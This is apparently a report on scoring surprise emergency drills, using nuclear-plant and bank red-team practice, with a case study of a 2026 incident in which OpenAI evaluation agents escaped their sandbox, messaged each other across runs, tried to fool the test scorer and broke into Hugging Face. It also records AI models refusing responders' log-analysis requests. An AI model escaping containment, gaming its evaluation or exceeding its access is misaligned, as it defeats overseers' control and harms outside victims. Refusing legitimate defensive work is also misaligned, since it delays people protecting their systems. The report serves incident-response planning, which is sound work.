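Suppose the readings reach the threshold for a general emergency at 10:00. The shift manager declares one at 10:12 and a colleague reaches the authorities at 10:25, so both actions succeed. The data needed for a recommendation arrive at 10:20, but staff don't decide on an evacuation until 10:38, three minutes late. They report that decision on time, at 10:45. The drill scores three out of four. If the manager had declared the wrong level, NEI would count one failure rather than four, because the later actions depended on the first.

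Accuracy depends partly on a notification form, which must give details such as the wind direction and whether radiation is escaping. Staff must also mark the event as a drill or as real, and they fail if they mark neither. Prompting by a controller towards the right answer also counts as a failure.

Under the nuclear rule, the clock starts only when operators could have seen the problem. In the earlier example of an AI company's 3 a.m. alert, the engineer needed 20 minutes to recognise a theft that had begun 80 minutes before the alert. The engineer would fail by five minutes, but those 80 minutes would not count. If the alert had never arrived, there would be nothing to score. This is fair to the engineer, but a company that used only this rule could get excellent scores with a monitoring system that detected nothing. It also needs to measure how long the system takes to raise an alert.

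### Two years of results

The score combines all the opportunities from the past eight quarters, in drills, exercises and real emergencies:

Score = 100 × timely and accurate actions ÷ opportunities

A score of 90% or more is green, and the plant can manage its own corrections under routine inspection. A score below 90% is white, which can bring more supervision, and one below 70% is yellow, which requires the NRC to take part in the corrections. The NRC set no red band because it had no data linking a particular drill score to a level of risk that would justify closing a plant.

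NEI's guideline includes a worked example:

| Eight quarters ending | Successful actions | Opportunities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1998 | 40 | 48 | 83.3% |
| Third quarter of 1998 | 63 | 72 | 87.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 1998 | 74 | 84 | 88.1% |
| The following quarter | 75 | 84 | 89.3% |

The plant in the example stays white throughout, even though its staff get 46 of the last 48 actions right. The main reason is the last quarter of 1997, when they got only 8 of 12 right. With 11 of 12 that quarter, the final score would have been 92.9%. A two-year window keeps a bad result in the score for longer, but it also makes the score slow to reflect a real improvement.

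Staff can also earn a green score while often getting at least one action wrong. If they had a 90% chance of getting each action right, independently of the others, they would get all four actions in a general emergency right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An AI company should therefore report how often staff got the whole response right, as well as the percentage of individual actions they got right.

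### Where the 90% came from

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how experts from the agency, the states and the industry chose the pass marks. They had inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, but no direct record of successes. They assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities and that staff had succeeded wherever an inspector reported no problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%.

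They then took the square root of the success rate, which gave 9.7 percentage points, and called it a standard deviation. Subtracting it from 96% gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%. For the yellow threshold, they subtracted three of these deviations from 96% and rounded the result up from 67% to 70%. The NRC concedes that this method may not be mathematically rigorous.

This calculation ignores the number of attempts, which affects the standard deviation of a success rate. The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 60 opportunities a year. For a plant with 120 independent opportunities over two years and a true success rate of 96%, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone would almost never take the measured rate below 90%. Chance matters more in practice, because the same crew may handle several opportunities in one drill. The 90% threshold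 may still be a sensible standard, but it rests on the experts' judgement.

The NRC had planned to score the three tasks separately, but it combined them because a plant would have only about five recommendations a year to score, too few for a useful percentage. An AI company will usually have even fewer results, so it should base its time limits on practical concerns, such as how quickly a thief could copy the weights, rather than on statistics.

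### Ways to raise the score without getting better

Plants may hold as many drills as they like, and extra drills can raise a low score. In NEI's example, six more successful actions in the final quarter would have raised the plant to 81 out of 90, exactly 90%. The NRC estimates that a crew's training session in a control-room simulator provides two opportunities, so three fully successful sessions would have been enough.

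Some NRC staff worried that this would make the score less meaningful, and the agency discussed limiting how many opportunities count. It decided against a limit because it wanted plants to practise more when their performance declined. That makes sense for training, but the lack of a limit weakens the score as a measurement, because the extra sessions may be easier than the drill that the plant's staff failed.

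NEI's rules prevent the crudest ways of inflating a score. A plant must say in advance which drills will count, and it cannot remove a result because staff did badly. It should remove a result if players learned the scenario beforehand. An AI company should adopt the first two rules, because otherwise its control team could raise the score by deciding afterwards that failed drills were "only for practice".

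A plant could also use the same few people every time. The NRC noted that a small team could go through numerous coached "dress rehearsals" before anyone assessed it. So the agency added a second score, the share of staff in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past eight quarters. The green threshold is 80%, which some inspectors thought too generous. The rules are also lenient, since coaching or evaluating a drill counts as taking part.

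*Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft from the industry group NEI, proposes a different kind of score for emergency preparedness. It would count how many times staff missed an objective over eight quarters, with one miss or none rated green and two or more rated yellow. A percentage encourages extra drills because each success dilutes the failures, whereas a count discourages them because each drill can only add misses. A security team judged by a count would soon ask for fewer and easier drills. A company that wants to give its board a count should therefore set the number of drills in advance.

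### Who keeps the score

Nuclear plants score their own exercises, and the NRC checks them. Its inspectors watch one full exercise at each plant every two years, and they also judge whether the plant can find its own mistakes. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), inspectors must keep the weaknesses they notice to themselves until the plant has finished its review and senior managers have seen the conclusions. The inspectors then compare their findings with the plant's. If the plant has missed or misjudged a weakness, its review may itself be deficient.

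An AI company could copy this with little effort. An outside assessor would write down what went wrong in a drill, seal the list, and open it after the company finished its after-action report. Anything on the assessor's list but not in the report would be something the company missed or preferred not to write down.

The NRC is reducing its role in plant oversight. In 2026 it estimated that changes to its programme would cut routine inspection hours by 38% while leaving independent oversight in place. The NRC also leads mock attacks that test the plants' guards, but will stop doing so by 2028. The plants will then run these drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). This may save money without much loss if the observers are strict, but a plant that designs the attack on itself has a reason to make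 it easy to handle.

### Nights, weekends and surprise

A success at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday counts the same as one at 3 a.m., so the timing of exercises depends on other rules. Changes to those rules have affected the required scenarios more than how much warning people get.

In 2001, federal criteria for nuclear plants called for some unannounced drills, exercises in varied weather, and scenarios that changed from year to year. But every exercise had to include a release of radiation beyond the plant, according to the Federal Register, so experienced players always knew roughly how it would end. The NRC (2011) adopted a rule requiring that the scenarios include attacks on plants, among other variations. EHS Today reported that accompanying guidance was meant to make exercises less predictable and avoid conditioning the players.

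The most disputed of the changes to emergency planning near nuclear plants required some exercises to assume that little or no harmful radiation escaped, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Evacs and drills pared near nuke plants* (2012). An exercise without a release gives local authorities less to practise, but people who expect every exercise to end in disaster may never learn to recognise a smaller emergency. An AI company should likewise let some of its 3 a.m. alerts turn out to be caused by an unregistered backup, and score whether the engineer restores the account promptly after finding out.

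The exercises themselves remained easy to anticipate. In *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Lochbaum (2016) complained that plants scheduled the two-yearly exercises many months ahead, on weekdays and during working hours, and that the exercises nearly always ended in time for people to go home as usual. Lochbaum still thought they had considerable value.

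As a warning about rehearsal, he described a reactor test at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Operators practised it in a simulator two days before, each with a colleague checking every step. In the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then turned it the wrong way three more times. Some of the people who ran the test had missed the rehearsal. The rehearsal also hadn't shown whether the checkers could spot a mistake, because the operators had done the steps correctly. A company that requires a second person to approve irreversible actions should occasionally give that person a wrong request in a drill to see whether they refuse it.

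Lochbaum suggested three ways to make a scheduled exercise more like a real emergency. The organisers could remove one or two of the main responders without warning, delay others as if they were driving in at night, or force a change of shift after three or four hours. These are good substitutes when a full surprise is too expensive or dangerous. For example, a company that has booked a day with its cloud provider can still choose a main responder by lot that morning, such as the head of security, and send them home.

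Under the NRC's current procedure, *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), the plant's planners, NRC inspectors and FEMA staff meet about 45 days before an exercise to go through the scenario. Inspectors are supposed to check that the scenario differs from recent ones and stays confidential, and the NRC may ask for a new exercise if too many players have seen it. Plants normally can't put players in position beforehand. The procedure doesn't include checks for a night-time start or a secret date, although other rules also govern exercises. Players who know the date will be rested and near a phone, even if the scenario surprises them.

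### How little a few passes prove

An AI company that holds one surprise drill a quarter and passes all four in a year might conclude that it is ready. The arithmetic supports a much weaker conclusion. If the company's true failure rate is p, and the drills are independent, its chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

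p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A company that would fail 53% of drills in the long run still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing four in a row, so 53% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after four passes. A company with four passes probably fails much less often than that, but the passes alone can't rule out a failure rate of one in two. One failure in ten drills raises the bound from 26% to 39%. For Hawaii's 26 clean runs of its missile checklist, the bound would have been 11%.

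The formula depends on several assumptions, and when one fails, the result usually looks better than it should. The formula assumes that the drills are independent, but if the same capable engineer was on call for all four, the company has tested one person four times. It also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but people learn, systems change and some scenarios are harder than others. The company has to count every drill, including any that it cancelled because the response was going badly. The bound applies only to emergencies like the ones in the drills, so a hundred passes on stolen passwords are little evidence that the company can handle a rogue agent.

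Few companies will ever hold 59 full drills of one kind, but a company can page its on-call engineer at a random hour each week and record whether someone answers within five minutes. In large drills, the margin matters as well as the result, but the formula counts a pass with 20 seconds to spare the same as one with 20 minutes to spare.

### What exercises improve

A score can show how well people performed in a drill, but not whether the drill made them better at handling a real emergency. Most research on whether drills improve readiness comes from health care and disaster management, and the evidence is strongest for the outcomes that are easiest to measure.

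Biddinger and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, concluded that exercises helped public health workers understand their roles, transferred knowledge between people and agencies, and exposed weaknesses in the wider system. The last benefit is probably the most important for a company that wants to know where its plan fails, although finding a weakness does not by itself improve the company's response.

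Perry (2004) tried to measure a change directly in *Disaster Exercise Outcomes for Professional Emergency Personnel and Citizen Volunteers*. In this quasi-experiment, which did not assign people to groups at random, police officers, firefighters and volunteers gave their views before and after a disaster exercise. Afterwards, they had a more favourable opinion of matters such as teamwork. This design is better than only asking people at the end whether the exercise was useful. However, people can become more confident in a team that has not improved, which would be harmful if the team was already overconfident.

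Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* and found much the same pattern. Participants commonly reported greater knowledge and confidence, but evidence about later performance was scarce. Skryabina and colleagues (2020) later studied health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing in England. Staff who had earlier taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared. This is encouraging because they had responded to a real attack, but they were still judging themselves, and keen or experienced staff may be more likely to join exercises.

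Better evidence is hard to get because large emergencies are rare and differ from one another. Nobody can observe how a hospital that drilled would have handled the same bombing without practice. Comparing organisations is also difficult, because those that drill often may have more money and better managers.

An AI company is in a better position to find out whether drills improve readiness, because its on-call teams deal with small real incidents all the time. It could randomly assign half its teams to start monthly surprise drills now and the rest to start six months later, and compare how fast the two groups recognise and contain ordinary faults in the meantime. It should use its normal incident records for this, so that the teams don't know which incidents are being compared. The result would be stronger evidence than a questionnaire, though it would not settle how either group would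 handle a theft of weights.

### The same failures again

For *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy studied reports on major American disasters and talked to experienced incident commanders. They found that the same problems kept recurring: uncoordinated leadership, failed communications, weak planning, resource shortages and poor dealings with the public. The commanders could often predict the next report's findings.

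Several of these problems appear in the cases described earlier. Hospital command centres and emergency departments lost track of each other, nobody was in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks, and officials in Hawaii thought they needed permission to correct a false alarm. These failures could have happened in an ordinary emergency. They occurred at the boundaries between teams' responsibilities, where people had not agreed beforehand who would decide or who would call whom.

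Outdated contact lists are the clearest example of a problem that a company should find before a surprise drill. The NRC's 2026 inspection procedure distinguishes between an authority that a plant could not reach and a delay that the plant could have foreseen and prevented, such as one caused by an old phone list. Inspectors treat the second as a failure to comply with the rules. They are right to do so, because a list goes out of date whenever someone on it changes jobs, and anyone can check it in advance.

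### Why fixes don't last

Donahue and Tuohy distinguish between identifying a lesson and learning it, which requires people to change what they do. Attention fades after an emergency, and the people who wrote the report return to their normal work. Agencies often review only their own part of the response, and may be reluctant to write down mistakes that could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. A report may also describe what went wrong without explaining why. A typical recommendation in such a report is "improve communication", which nobody could show had been completed.

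In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that organisations often produce after-action reports to show that they have responded, whether or not anyone has learned anything. The phrase "fantasy documents" comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who used it for plans that reassure the public about disasters no one knows how to control. An AI company would be tempted to do the same if a regulator or customer asked only whether it had written a report. It would be better to ask the company to demonstrate that one fix from its previous report works.

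The usual remedy is to give every fix an owner, a deadline and a retest. The owner should have enough authority and money to make the change. An engineer can update a contact list, for example, but cannot settle a dispute between two vice-presidents over who may withdraw a model. If the owner misses the deadline, the problem should automatically go to their manager. The retest matters most, because without it an owner can mark a problem as fixed after writing a new procedure, even if the night shift never reads it.

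How much retesting a fix needs depends on the fault. If an engineer failed to reach a manager because the number was wrong, one successful call to the new number is enough until someone changes jobs again. Fixes to people's behaviour take more drills to confirm. Suppose engineers hesitated too long to suspend an account in 40% of drills, and the company responded with a training course that had no effect. Each later drill would still have a 60% chance of success, so the company would need six successes in a row before the chance of such a run without any improvement fell below 5% (0.6⁶ is about 4.7%).

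The NRC's inspectors reason similarly, without the arithmetic. They don't take one success by a well-drilled team as proof that a plant has solved a problem, or one recurrence as proof that the correction failed. When a weakness returns, they check the records of earlier drills, training and real events for a pattern. An AI company could do this only if it kept its old after-action reports in one place and described similar faults in the same terms.

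There is little evidence that this system improves real responses. In explaining the participation score, the NRC says that wide participation in drills, combined with inspections of how plants find and correct weaknesses, works better than its earlier practice of infrequent direct inspection. But it calls this a "premise" and supports it with reasoning rather than a comparison of plants. The case for owners, deadlines and retests is mainly that they take little effort and that going without them has failed so often. A company can at least measure whether they work on its own faults by recording what share of the problems found in one year's drills recur in the next, when a different crew is on duty and nobody has told it what to expect.

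## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as an unplanned test

A real emergency tests much the same things as a drill, including whether staff recognise the problem, whether they can stop it and whom they tell. In July 2026, one incident tested both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment failed to isolate the models from the internet, and AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face.

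The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer for OpenAI's test worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR found that they could already produce them.

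The agents gained far more access than they used. They took administrator control of several groups of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they read was in five datasets that seemed connected to the test, according to the part of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### From the first signs to the public acknowledgement

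Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. Hugging Face supplied the dates of the attack's first and last actions. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to a shared software service inside OpenAI, the first known case |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages there and using the internet without permission |
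| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find a break-in to the shared service and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| July 11, 04:38 | The agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
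| July 13, 14:14 | The agents take their last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
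| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

Nobody outside OpenAI has fully checked its account of its response. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 agent transcripts, but they studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and 13. The company's investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope, and they did not see its report before publication. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, not conducting an independent audit. Still, the times in OpenAI's report make the company look slow, so it probably did not skew them in its own favour.

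### The intervals

| Interval | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to investigation | Unclear | About a month, from late May to June 27 |
| Intrusion to detection | Under a day, or about two days | 8 days 7 hours |
| Detection to containment | About two days, or under a day | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping the evaluation |
| Containment to attribution | 7 days | 6 to 30 hours |
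| Attribution to notification | Went public 4 days before attribution | Told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day |

The times given here are counted from when the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's time to detect would be eleven and a half days if counted from when the agents reached the internet.

Hugging Face has two possible values in the middle rows because accounts of when it detected the attack conflict. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dated detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. Both could be right if software flagged the attack on Saturday and staff recognised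 it on Monday. The total time is more certain, at just under 58 hours from the agents' first data theft to their last recovered action.

OpenAI's containment figure understates how long containment took, because it covers only the time until responders began shutting down the evaluation. They blocked new runs by July 20 and reported on July 23 that they had shut down every use of the research model's family, but they found and shut down one more copy on July 29.

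### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw agents breaking the rules on internet access. OpenAI does not say in its report whom the team told, if anyone.

The second was the June 27 alert, about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to the hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have felt that the source explained the alert, since a test of hacking ability sets off hacking alerts. But tracing the activity to the evaluation did not make it harmless, and nobody had designed the evaluation to let agents talk to one another.

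A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. Responders opened a security incident on July 5. About five and a half hours later, they had blocked the weaknesses they had found and had a rebuilt version running. They reported the flaw to the software's developer the next day. The technical repair was quick, but the leaders of OpenAI's incident response still did not know about the agents' messages or their significance, even though responders had identified the messages eight days earlier. The company resumed its evaluations on July 7, and within about a day agents found a new way onto the internet.

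At OpenAI, one team had seen the rule-breaking and another had traced the messages, but the people who approved the restart apparently knew about neither. The hospital command centres in RAND's exercises lost track of their emergency departments in much the same way.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for July 8 to 19, when agents attacked another company for days and nobody at OpenAI noticed. On June 27, however, the tool worked and the investigation was accurate, and the failure was in the decision that followed. Better monitoring alone would have produced more alerts, which people could also have explained away.

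### Why Hugging Face lost time

Hugging Face detected the attack with AI tools that sift security data and connect weak signals. The tools identified a wider attack, but the alert was not marked critical, so it did not immediately page the on-call team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives a harsher account, in which several security systems produced signals but nobody connected them during the attack. In both accounts, the systems had picked up signs of the attack, and the delay was in getting that information to a person.

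The number of events made this harder. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposted an extract in which the company explained that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security executives, wrote on a page for SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe looked too minor to escalate.

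The agents did nearly two-thirds of their work over a weekend, on Saturday and Sunday, July 11 and 12. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week". An afternoon drill on an ordinary Saturday could have shown the need for that change beforehand.

A second delay came when commercial AI models blocked responders' requests for help reading the attack logs, because the models' safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days.

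It is unclear whether the refusals prolonged the attack. Hugging Face described them as a problem for its log analysis, while Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese model helped end the attack. Lee and Hugging Face both sensibly concluded that responders should choose and test a fallback model before they need it.

Once its staff understood what was happening, Hugging Face responded well. They closed the way in, cut off the agents and replaced the stolen credentials. According to Lee, they also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, because they could not tell stray test code from malicious software. The company told the public three days after the attack ended, having already reported the incident to law enforcement. It was right not to wait until it knew who was responsible, because finding out took another four days.

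### How OpenAI identified its own agents

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached its data. OpenAI dates this contact to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. Neither company connected the attack to OpenAI's agents at the time. If they had compared technical records then, they might have identified the agents three or four days sooner, although it is unclear how much Hugging Face had found by that point.

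The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It came on Sunday, July 19, at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI's earlier alerts, on June 27 and July 5, also came on weekends. Lochbaum's complaint that nuclear plants hold their big exercises on weekdays applies here too, because a company that drills only in office hours would not have practiced for an alert at any of these times.

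OpenAI has published when the July 19 alert fired but not when someone recognised it as a real incident, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the next five and a half hours responders spent deciding whether it was real and how much they spent stopping the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and created a new administrator account. They also solved one of their assigned tasks three minutes before responders began shutting down the evaluation.

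On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the same day that it identified its own agents as the attackers, but mainly because Hugging Face supplied the missing evidence. The incident therefore shows little about how quickly OpenAI would notify a company that had not noticed a break-in.

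In its first public acknowledgement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to the August report, the team discovered unusual activity six days after the attack had ended, and at first did not connect the two.

### Other incidents that summer

Test environments at other companies had failed too. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Given that timing, the companies may have found these incidents only when they went back through their records, which would point to weak detection, or they may have already known and said nothing. A drill could help with weak detection, but it would do little about a failure to disclose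 unless the company treated notifying outsiders as part of the exercise.

Notification took much longer in another case involving OpenAI. In June 2026, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least two months, compared with nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's data to the call on July 20. How much of it was OpenAI's fault depends on whether its staff failed to detect the breach until September or knew in June and did not tell the government.

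The main difference may be that Hugging Face was looking for its attacker. It had detected the break-in, published an account and kept records that OpenAI could match. A victim that doesn't notice a break-in depends entirely on the company running the agent to detect it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan addresses most of the failures in its timeline. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a given evaluation at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including agents coordinating across separate runs. It will also set out who can pause an activity, who contacts affected outsiders and who approves a restart.

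The plan does not mention drills for the people who would do these things. OpenAI will regularly use its own models to attack its research systems, set traps for misbehaving agents and run automatic checks of its security controls. These measures test software, but they could also test people if the company occasionally let the resulting alerts go to on-call staff who did not know their cause. Hugging Face's July 16 list of fixes does not mention drills either.

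A drill might expose a weakness in the false-alarm exception to OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. In June, responders found the true cause of the alert and let the evaluation run. Under the new rule, a tired engineer at 5 a.m. could still let an evaluation run by reasoning that the alert came from a hacking test and was therefore false. The list of behaviours that require escalation should prevent this, but only if the engineer remembers that it includes messages between agents.

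### What critics say is missing

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August report met part of that request, but Forlini noted that it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents and the real examples of agents' messages staff had shown at Black Hat. It also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines.

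METR's access also had limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' account except a general description of the terms. The researchers said the removals did not matter to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their editing decisions. Before METR published its findings, The Decoder reported that METR was calling for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

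OpenAI has left out the details about people that matter most to anyone planning a drill. It has not published what the on-call staff knew on June 27, whether they consulted anyone, or what standard they applied, and it has not explained why their discovery did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 outage. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may answer these questions later. It also has reasons for caution, since Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in the week of the report.

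### Questions for a drill before July

A drill in the spring of 2026 could have tested whether OpenAI's staff knew who may stop an evaluation when an alert comes from a test that is supposed to involve hacking, and what evidence that person needs. It could also have tested whether a researcher who saw agents breaking a rule knew whom to tell, and whether the report would reach the security team. After a simulated shutdown, the control team could have watched who approved the restart and whether they asked what the agents had been doing as well as which software needed repair. The team could also have timed how long staff took to stop every run of one evaluation.

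The obvious questions for a drill at Hugging Face were whether a serious alert on a Saturday would reach a person and whether the investigators' AI tools would accept real attack data. One engineer with an old log file could have answered the second question in an hour, without a no-notice drill.

A less obvious exercise would have begun with the control team telling OpenAI's responders that an unknown AI agent had attacked a company they work with. It would have tested whether the responders only checked if OpenAI had been attacked too, or whether anyone also searched OpenAI's own records for the attacker.

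Good drill questions are easy to write in hindsight. Agents had misused a few Hugging Face accounts in May, but on June 27 the attack on the company's systems had not begun, and the staff on duty saw the sort of alert that a hacking test could be expected to produce. If a control team had staged that alert in early June, its evaluators might have marked "let it run" as the correct response. Hardly anyone would have written a scenario in which 1,200 agents organised themselves, and no drill of the responders would have found the unknown software flaws that the agents used.

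This objection defeats the claim that a drill would have prevented the attack. It is much weaker against the questions, because a company could ask most of them without knowing what the agents would do. Any company with an on-call list can ask whether it works on Saturdays. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI had a more specific reason to ask, since in May one of its teams had seen agents go online without permission. Only the exercise about news from outside seems to depend on hindsight, because before July 2026 few companies would have thought to suspect themselves.

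OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the staff already had enough information on June 27 to justify a pause. They knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, and no customer depended on the evaluation. They could have paused it for a day while they asked other teams what the messages meant. If the answer had been reassuring, the company would have lost only a day of testing.

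## A surprise drill for stolen model weights

OpenAI could have prevented further harm by stopping its evaluation at almost any point in July 2026, but a company whose weights are being copied out of its network has to act before the copy is complete. A drill for weight theft therefore has to compare the company's response time with the time a transfer takes. The closest existing practice is a covert attack test of a bank, in which hired testers attack live systems without the bank's security staff knowing it is a test.

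### Covert attack tests of banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a common method for these tests called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). Some banks volunteer for the tests. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires others to take them, and significant banks must do so at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The Bank of England has run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014.

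Very few people at the bank know about the test. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for the compulsory tests, limits the information to the control team, the board, the hired companies and the supervising authority. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the control group can usually include only one expert on each tested system. Its other members are senior staff who receive incident reports, so they learn when the defenders notice something and can stop them from calling the police.

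A bank that fears a bad result might warn its defenders of a test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the hired testers to tell the regulator if they suspect this. In a TIBER-EU test, an official can refuse to certify the result. An AI company running its own drill has nobody in either role, so it should ask an outside assessor to certify that the night shift had no warning.

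Another outside company designs the scenarios. It studies which criminals or governments might attack the bank, how they work and what they could already learn about it, such as passwords for sale online. The head of the control team then chooses at least three scenarios. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires that together they cover an interrupted service, corrupted data and a leak of confidential information. One may involve a kind of attack nobody has seen yet. For each system, the control team also sets at least one "flag", or goal for the testers to try to reach.

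The whole process takes most of a year:

| Stage | TIBER-EU | CBEST (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attack | 2–3 weeks to plan, then at least 12 weeks | 14 weeks, including planning |
| Closing stage | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's checks | 4 weeks |

A 12-week attack lets the testers move slowly, as a patient intruder would. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and must record it. Allowing leg-ups is sensible because a bank with strong outer defences would otherwise learn nothing about its inner ones.

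### How banks limit the damage and review the test

The ECB acknowledges that a test on live systems could crash them or expose data. Banks therefore check their backups and assess the risks beforehand, and the control team can halt the test at any time. Contracts forbid the testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees, or to destroy equipment without permission. In CBEST, testers can stop once they are in a position to launch a destructive attack.

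The Commission's rules also require the control team to consider harm the defenders might cause. This may be the greater danger at an AI company, where an engineer who believes someone is stealing the weights might disconnect a whole data centre.

If a defender catches the testers, the control team can propose a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, the defenders and testers can work through the remaining steps together.

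Once the attack phase ends, the bank tells its defenders that they have been in a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders then compare it with their own records. Both sides go through the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, on anything the test left open. The ECB made this exercise mandatory when it aligned TIBER-EU with the new law.

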